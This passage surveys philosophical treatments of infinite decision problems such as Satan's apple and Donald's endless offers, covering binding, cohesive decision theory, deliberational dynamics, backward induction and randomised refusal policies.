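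Other philosophers disagree. Sergio Tenenbaum, whose work Andreou discusses, holds that someone may be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment during it. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou also surveys arguments that a rational person can be resolute, meaning she can keep to a plan even when her present preferences go against it. According to some of these arguments, it can be rational not to reconsider. The philosopher Pruss suggests on his blog that choosing a strategy and sticking to it no matter what is a good way to handle Satan's apple.

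Arntzenius and colleagues could agree that this would save Eve, because they count the ability to follow a plan unreflectively as a way of binding oneself. The remaining dispute is whether someone who lacks that ability is less than fully rational, but calling her irrational wouldn't help her decide whether to take the next slice.

### Meacham's objection

Meacham attributes to Arntzenius and colleagues a "Binding Principle", that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for people who can't bind themselves. Their paper never states the principle, but they confirmed to him that they hold it. Elga, one of the colleagues, pointed out that it needs an exception. A rule of maximising expected utility if you can bind yourself and minimising it if you can't would be terrible, even though it goes wrong only for people who can't.

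Meacham thinks the principle would cause trouble for causal decision theory itself. In Newcomb's problem, you may take both of two boxes or only the first. A nearly perfect predictor has put a million dollars in the first box if she predicted that you would take only that one, and nothing if she predicted that you would take both. The second box always holds a thousand dollars. Causal decision theorists take both, since their choice can't change what is already there. Evidential decision theorists take only the first and usually end up far richer, which they use as an objection to causal decision theory, known as the "why ain'cha rich?" argument.

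One reply is that evidential decision theorists also end up poor in some cases. In Allan Gibbard and William Harper's version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. Evidential and causal decision theorists then take both boxes whatever they see, and since the predictor foresees this, they usually get only a thousand dollars. In an example from Arntzenius, you bet on ten baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and the Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees gains $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox gains $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it. An evidential decision theorist bets on the Red Sox every time, because if she hears that she will win, she prefers winning $2 to winning $1, and if she hears that she will lose, she prefers losing $1 to losing $2. Over the series she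 can expect to lose $7, while a causal decision theorist, who always bets on the Yankees, can expect to gain $7.

If evidential decision theorists could bind themselves in advance, they would bind themselves to taking one transparent box and to betting on the Yankees, and they would do well, so under the Binding Principle neither case counts against evidential decision theory. But binding doesn't help a causal decision theorist in Newcomb's problem if the predictor made her prediction before he was born, because nothing he does can affect it. So if causal decision theorists use the Binding Principle to explain why Eve's expulsion doesn't count against their theory, they can no longer use those two cases to answer the "why ain'cha rich?" argument.

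Meacham rejects the principle mainly because a case in which the agent can bind herself is different from one in which she can't. He compares it with a defence of causal decision theory that appeals to mixed acts, which are decisions to let a chance device choose. In Death in Damascus, Death has predicted whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo and will be waiting in the predicted city. As soon as the man settles on one city, he expects Death to be there, and causal decision theory favours the other. If he could toss a coin whose result Death couldn't predict, he would have an even chance of surviving. But that would be a much better situation, and it doesn't show what he should do without a coin. Similarly, Meacham argues, the fact that Eve would be fine if she could bind herself doesn't excuse a theory that leads her to disaster when she can't.

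Meacham accepts the weaker principle that if no rule could avoid a bad result without binding, the result isn't the fault of any particular rule. This principle would still protect causal decision theory if every rule led Eve to take the whole apple, so he offers a rule that doesn't.

### Acting as you would have bound yourself to act

He calls the rule cohesive decision theory, or committal decision theory in a 2009 draft. It evaluates comprehensive strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem that a person might face. The value of a strategy CS is its expected utility from the person's starting point:

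CoEU(CS) = Σᵢ ic(wᵢ : CS) · iu(wᵢ)

Each wᵢ is a way things might turn out, and iu(wᵢ) is its utility for her at the start. On the causal reading, ic(wᵢ : CS) is her initial confidence that things would turn out that way if she followed the strategy. On the evidential reading, it is her initial confidence that they will turn out that way, given that she follows it. At each point, she should choose the act that a strategy with the highest value assigns. In effect, she does what she would have bound herself to do if she could have. What she learns still matters, because a strategy can assign different acts to different states of belief.

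Several people asked Meacham why anyone should be guided by her initial beliefs instead of her current ones. He answers that this objection begs the question if it assumes that being reasonable means maximising expected utility by one's current beliefs. He also suggests that the initial beliefs could be those a person ought to have before getting any evidence. Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* describes a similar idea as cooperating with your past self.

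None of Eve's strategies has the highest value, so Meacham needs his rule that permits any strategy within a tiny margin of the upper limit. If the margin is a thousandth, Eve may follow a strategy of stopping after ten slices, after eleven or after a million. The theory permits her to stop but, as Meacham says in a footnote, doesn't require her to. After ten slices, some permitted strategy includes taking the eleventh, and the same is true of every later slice. She could therefore take the whole apple, which no permitted strategy allows, without ever making a choice that the theory forbids.

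Cohesive decision theory doesn't lead Eve to disaster, as causal decision theory does in the no-influence case, but it doesn't prevent disaster either. Meacham notes that the theories of Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen are stricter, since they require her to stop where she planned to stop. But they prevent disaster only if she has already made a plan, and he counts it as an advantage of his own theory that it doesn't depend on earlier commitments.

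In the draft, Meacham concedes two other drawbacks. On the evidential version, someone who can see a million dollars in one transparent box and a thousand in the other should leave the thousand behind. Under the theory, an alcoholic should also go to a bar whose atmosphere she enjoys, even though she believes she will probably start drinking there, because the best strategy is to go and not drink. The second drawback seems more serious, since she would be ignoring what she will probably do next, much as Donald does.

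### Settling the question by deliberation

Bartha, Barker and Hájek explore a way for Eve to use predictions about her own choices. They build on the work of Brian Skyrms. According to *Dynamic Deliberation*, Skyrms represents a person's indecision by assigning a probability to each act she is considering. As she deliberates, the acts that look better become more probable.

In a simplified version of the story, God expels Eve only if she takes the whole apple. Let *qₙ* be her confidence that she would take slice *n* if she had taken all the slices before it. The risk in taking slice *n* is that she will go on to take all the rest, which has probability *qₙ*₊₁ × *qₙ*₊₂ × *qₙ*₊₃ × …. If this risk is low enough, taking the slice looks better and *qₙ* rises, but if it is too high, *qₙ* falls.

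If Eve is 99 per cent confident of taking each slice when she comes to it, she is sure that she will stop somewhere, because multiplying 0.99 by itself for ever gives zero. Every slice therefore looks safe, and her confidence that she will take it goes up. If her chance of refusing slice *n* is instead 1/2ⁿ, taking slice 10 would leave her with about a 99.9 per cent chance of taking all the rest. Refusing slice 10 therefore looks better, and her confidence that she will take it goes down. Her deliberation has not settled in either case.

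Bartha, Barker and Hájek prove that Eve's deliberation settles only when every *qₙ* is exactly 0 or 1. The proof uses the sum of her chances of refusing, 1 − *qₙ*. If the sum is infinite, as in the 99 per cent example, taking looks better at every slice, so every *qₙ* between 0 and 1 rises. If the sum is finite, the risk approaches certainty as the slices go on, so beyond some point every *qₙ* below 1 falls and only 1 is stable. Only finitely many earlier slices can then be uncertain, and the last of these is unstable too, because its *qₙ* rises if Eve is sure to refuse some later slice and falls if she is sure to take them all.

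At one such resting point, Eve is sure that she will take a million slices and refuse the next, and there are others for every other stopping place. At another, she is sure that she will take the whole apple, but this is a resting point only because the model never changes a probability of exactly 1. If she had the slightest doubt about taking one slice and none about the others, refusing that slice would look better and her doubt would grow. Deliberation can therefore lead her away from disaster, but it doesn't show her which stopping place to choose.

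This escape depends on the simplification. In the original story, refusing one slice doesn't save Eve, because she may still take infinitely many others. So in the no-influence case, taking a slice looks better whatever she predicts about the rest, and every *qₙ* between 0 and 1 rises. The model better fits the final-refusal version of Donald's story, where a single refusal is enough to get him out of Hell.

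## When refusing ends the offers: foresight and where to stop

In the final-refusal version, Donald can say no only once. He then spends whatever Heaven he has earned and stays in Purgatory for good.

If Donald would refuse on some later evening, he gains by accepting tonight, but if he would accept every later offer, he should refuse now. Choosing by predicting one's later choices is called backward induction, which Gustafsson uses throughout his book on money pumps. If there were a hundred offers, Donald would accept the hundredth, and knowing that, he would accept the ninety-ninth, and so on back to the first. This reasoning can't start the same way in an endless series, because there is no last offer.

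### Why accepting everything can't be required

Gustafsson avoids this problem with a proof by contradiction. In his example, an exploiter offers you a little more money at each step. If you refuse once, the offers end and you keep what you have, but if you accept them all, you must give everything back and pay something extra.

The same proof applies to Donald. Suppose that rationality requires him to accept every offer, and that he expects to do what rationality requires. On the first evening, he predicts that if he accepts, he will accept all the other offers. His choice is then effectively between Hell for ever and Purgatory for ever, so he should refuse. This contradicts the supposition, so rationality can't require him to accept every offer.

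Rationality might still allow Donald to accept every offer. To rule that out, Gustafsson uses a stricter rule, preventative backward induction. Under this rule, an option is irrational if some rationally allowed way of continuing from it ends worse than anything the alternative could rationally lead to. If rationality allowed Donald to accept everything, endless Hell would be one of the allowed results of accepting tonight. Refusing can only lead to Purgatory, so he would have to refuse. The rule is very cautious, since one allowed path to disaster makes an option irrational however unlikely Donald is to take it. That seems too strict for everyday choices, but it is easier to accept when the disaster is eternal.

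In a footnote, Gustafsson contrasts his result with the claim by Arntzenius and colleagues that someone who can neither bind herself nor influence her later choices must accept every offer. He points out that his proof assumes neither power. But the two sides disagree less than this suggests, because the 2004 claim is about Eve, who will be offered the later slices whether or not she takes this one. Applying the proof to her means supposing that rationality requires her to take every slice. At slice 1, she then predicts that she will take all the others whatever she does now. On Meacham's figures, taking slice 1 leaves her with −9 and refusing it leaves her with −9.5, so she takes it, and there is no contradiction.

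The proof works for Donald because his refusal cancels the later offers. He may not be able to influence how he would answer them, but he can make sure he never hears them. Arntzenius and colleagues never claim that he must accept every offer if one refusal ends the series.

This also limits Gustafsson's defence of money-pump arguments. An exploiter could get round the proof by continuing to make offers after a refusal and penalising only those who accept infinitely many, which would put his victims in Eve's position.

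### No plan is right on every evening

One can take the reasoning further than Gustafsson does. Suppose a plan specifies what Donald would do on each evening if he got that far, and he foresees that he would follow the plan. Is there a plan that gives the right choice for every evening?

No plan is right on every evening. If he plans to accept every offer, he should refuse tonight. Suppose instead that he plans to refuse on some evening, say the eleventh. That is right only if, after accepting on the eleventh, he would accept every later offer. But then he would be making a mistake on the twelfth, when he should refuse because he would accept every offer after that. So the plan is wrong on either the eleventh evening or the twelfth, and the same argument applies to any other evening he might choose.

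This has the same structure as the philosopher Stephen Yablo's paradox, in which each person in an endless queue says that everybody behind him is saying something false. If one of them is right, everybody behind him is wrong. But then the next person is right, because everybody behind that person is wrong too. If none of them is right, they are all right, because each correctly says that everybody behind him is wrong.

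Tossing a coin doesn't help Donald. After ten acceptances, leaving it to a coin makes sense only if accepting and refusing are equally good, since otherwise he should do the better one. Refusing tonight is worth 10. If he accepts, he could refuse tomorrow and get 11, so accepting tonight is worth at least 11 if he chooses well tomorrow, with or without a coin. Accepting is therefore strictly better. The same is true every evening, so if Donald could always rely on himself to choose well, he would never refuse. But then he would be in Hell for ever, which means he wasn't choosing well. This argument doesn't depend on whether endless Hell counts as minus infinity or merely as very bad.

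The way out is to stop assuming that Donald would choose well on evenings he never reaches. Gustafsson finds it implausible, in ordinary finite cases, that rationality requires you to keep trusting yourself after you have chosen irrationally. Suppose Donald thinks that if he accepted tonight, he would never stop. Then he is right to refuse, and he never gets the chance to make the mistakes he foresees. His view of himself is coherent and keeps him out of Hell, but he gives up every point he could have had. If he could trust himself to refuse tomorrow, he would do better to accept tonight.

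### Walking away at once

Gustafsson's proof does not imply that Donald should refuse the first offer, and Gustafsson warns against a general rule of taking the first way out. Suppose that before the usual offers begin, God lets Donald settle for one day in Hell and then Purgatory, with no Heaven in between. If Donald followed the rule, he would accept and end up with −1, although by waiting one more evening he could have gone straight to Purgatory and ended up with 0.

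Instead, Gustafsson sketches a test. You consider the possible rationales for your choice, discard any that you would no longer find compelling later if you followed it, and act on whichever of the rest leads to the best result. He thinks that not paying for something you could keep for free is a rationale that survives. A rationale for going further supports either accepting everything, which is disastrous, or stopping at some particular number. But there is nothing special about that number, so when you reach it, you won't see why you should stop there. If you planned to stop after a googolplex of steps (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros), he says, you would then prefer to go on for another googolplex. Choosing the number at random at the start wouldn't help either, since you would care no more about a random number when you reached it.

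For Donald, this means refusing the first offer and getting 0. He gives up a sure gain, but he would also give one up by refusing on any other evening. Gustafsson accepts this and counts only exploitation as a sign of irrationality, because if giving up a sure gain also counted, anyone facing such a series would be irrational whatever they did.

The test seems to undermine its own advice. Gustafsson holds that what you should do at any point depends only on what you can still reach from there, a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability. On the second evening, Donald faces the same choices as on the first, except that every stopping point is worth one point more. If he should walk away on the first evening, he should also walk away on the second. But if he foresees that he will walk away on the second evening, he should accept on the first and leave on the second with +1. Separability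 rules out the reply that the first evening is special because Donald could then keep what he started with, since that would make his starting point matter on the second evening.

### Refusing by chance

Gustafsson thinks someone who can randomise would do better to refuse each offer with the same small probability *p*. Donald then accepts exactly *n* offers with probability *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ, and accepts (1 − *p*)/*p* on average. If *p* is 1/100, the average is 99, but one time in a hundred he would refuse the first offer and get nothing, about half the time he would leave with 68 points or fewer, and about one time in 150 he would spend more than 500 days in Hell before leaving. As with accidental refusals, he would still be sure to leave eventually.

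As long as *p* is above zero, a smaller *p* is better, and not just on average. For any number of offers, Donald is more likely to accept at least that many if *p* is 1/1,000 than if it is 1/100. No choice of *p* is best, because any positive *p* can be made smaller, and if *p* is zero he never leaves. The discontinuity at infinity is still there, but it now occurs when *p* reaches zero.

Gustafsson also points out that you may be tempted to roll again when the result is to refuse. Suppose *p* is 1/100 and Donald gets that result after accepting thirty offers. If he refuses, he ends with 30 points. If he ignores the result and goes back to the rule tomorrow, he gains one point for tonight's offer and can expect another 99 later, for an average total of 130. He would have the same reason to ignore every later result to refuse. The rule is safe only if he can't override a refusal, either because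 he refuses by accident, as when he misspeaks, or because he has arranged in advance to be bound by the die.

### What a limited Donald can carry out

In his 2013 LessWrong post *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options*, Stuart Armstrong imagines spending an hour thinking about God's offer, in a version where one refusal ends the deal. There are infinitely many possible stopping points, but a real decision-maker can choose among only finitely many decisions in that hour. One might pick a number and resolve to stop there, promise to reject everything, accept today's offer and hope that something turns up, or sing songs. Each decision will have some outcome, so one can estimate its expected utility and choose the best.

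What Donald should do depends on what he knows about himself. If he has "no self discipline where cake and Heaven are concerned", as Armstrong puts it, he should refuse immediately. If he is sure to keep his resolutions, he should pick a large number. This seems the right way to pose the question, because it doesn't assume Donald has powers he lacks.

But it doesn't make him any better at stopping. He can choose the large number only if he will still stick to it when he gets there, so the advice for a Donald who can't bind himself is much the same as Gustafsson's.

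Armstrong's other policies include refusing as soon as possible, because there is some chance of getting stuck in Hell for ever, and accepting everything, relying on eventually giving God the wrong answer by accident. Which of these is better depends on how the chance of an accident changes over time. If the chance is constant, Donald is sure to get out eventually, but if it starts at one half and halves each evening, he has about a 29 per cent chance of never leaving.

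Donald could also count the days and refuse when he loses count. Armstrong connects this policy with Busy Beaver numbers, which measure the longest time a computer program of a given size can run, among programs that eventually stop. These numbers grow so fast that no program can calculate them all. He concludes that any limited agent has a best policy among those it can carry out, but will probably never find it. The comparison applies if Donald has unlimited paper. If he has only twenty binary digits of memory, and every evening is otherwise the same, he can count at most 1,048,576 evenings, or about 2,900 years, before he returns to an earlier state and starts repeating himself.

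On this view, some agents do better than others. Armstrong compares this to AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent that no computable agent can match, and notes that any computable approximation to it can be improved on. His approach would not help a being with unlimited computing power, since it really would have infinitely many options. One commenter objects that looking for limits in memory or computing power only avoids the real problem, which is that there is no maximum. That is true of the abstract problem, but Donald has only limited memory to use in answering God.

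Another difficulty is how long Donald should think. Armstrong says the hour is only for convenience, but that if one decides second by second, "think some more" will nearly always look best. A Donald who deliberated this way might never give God an answer, because he would keep putting off his decision for the same reason he puts off Heaven.

In a follow-up post, *Higher than the most high* (2013), Armstrong credits the commenter Wei Dai with pointing out that some random policies have infinite expected utility. For example, Donald could start with the number 1, toss a coin until it lands tails, and add a zero for every head. He would accept one offer with probability 1/2, ten with probability 1/4, a hundred with probability 1/8, and so on. The average number of offers accepted is infinite, although accepting exactly a thousand would do better seven times out of eight. Armstrong replied that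 even this policy isn't the best, because Donald could follow it and then accept one more offer.

### Ahead overall, behind every day

Infinite averages can also make it unclear whether a deal is good. *Double Up on Heaven*, by Casper Storm Hansen, describes an afterlife in which, with probability 1, a man will spend twice as many days in Heaven as in Hell, yet every day has negative expected value.

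A die is enough to produce this effect. Suppose Donald spends day 1 in Hell and then rolls. If he rolls a six, he spends two days in Heaven and then goes to Purgatory forever. Otherwise he stays in Hell until the end of day 3 and rolls again. A six now gives him six days in Heaven, and any other roll keeps him in Hell until the end of day 9. Each failed roll triples his total time in Hell, and a six always gives him twice as many days in Heaven as he has spent in Hell.

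| Days | Chance of Hell | Chance of Heaven | Chance of Purgatory | Expected value of each day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2–3 | 5/6 | 1/6 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 4–9 | 25/36 | 5/36 | 6/36 | −0.56 |
| 10–27 | 125/216 | 25/216 | 66/216 | −0.46 |

After the first day, Donald is always five times as likely to be in Hell as in Heaven. But he is sure to roll a six eventually, and whenever he does, he has a net gain. The gain is one point if the six comes on the first roll, three if it comes on the second, and nine if it comes on the third.

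Both calculations are correct, but they give different answers because Donald's expected stay is infinite. Each failed roll triples the time he has to spend in Hell, while his chance of reaching the next roll falls by only a sixth. Adding up his prospects by when he rolls the six gives plus infinity, while adding them up day by day gives minus infinity.

This can't happen if Donald refuses each offer with a fixed chance of 1/100, because his total time in Hell and Heaven averages 297 days. Each of the first 103 days has a negative expected value, since he is more likely to be in Hell than in Heaven, but every day from day 104 on has a positive expected value. These expected values add up to +99, which is also the average of his possible totals.
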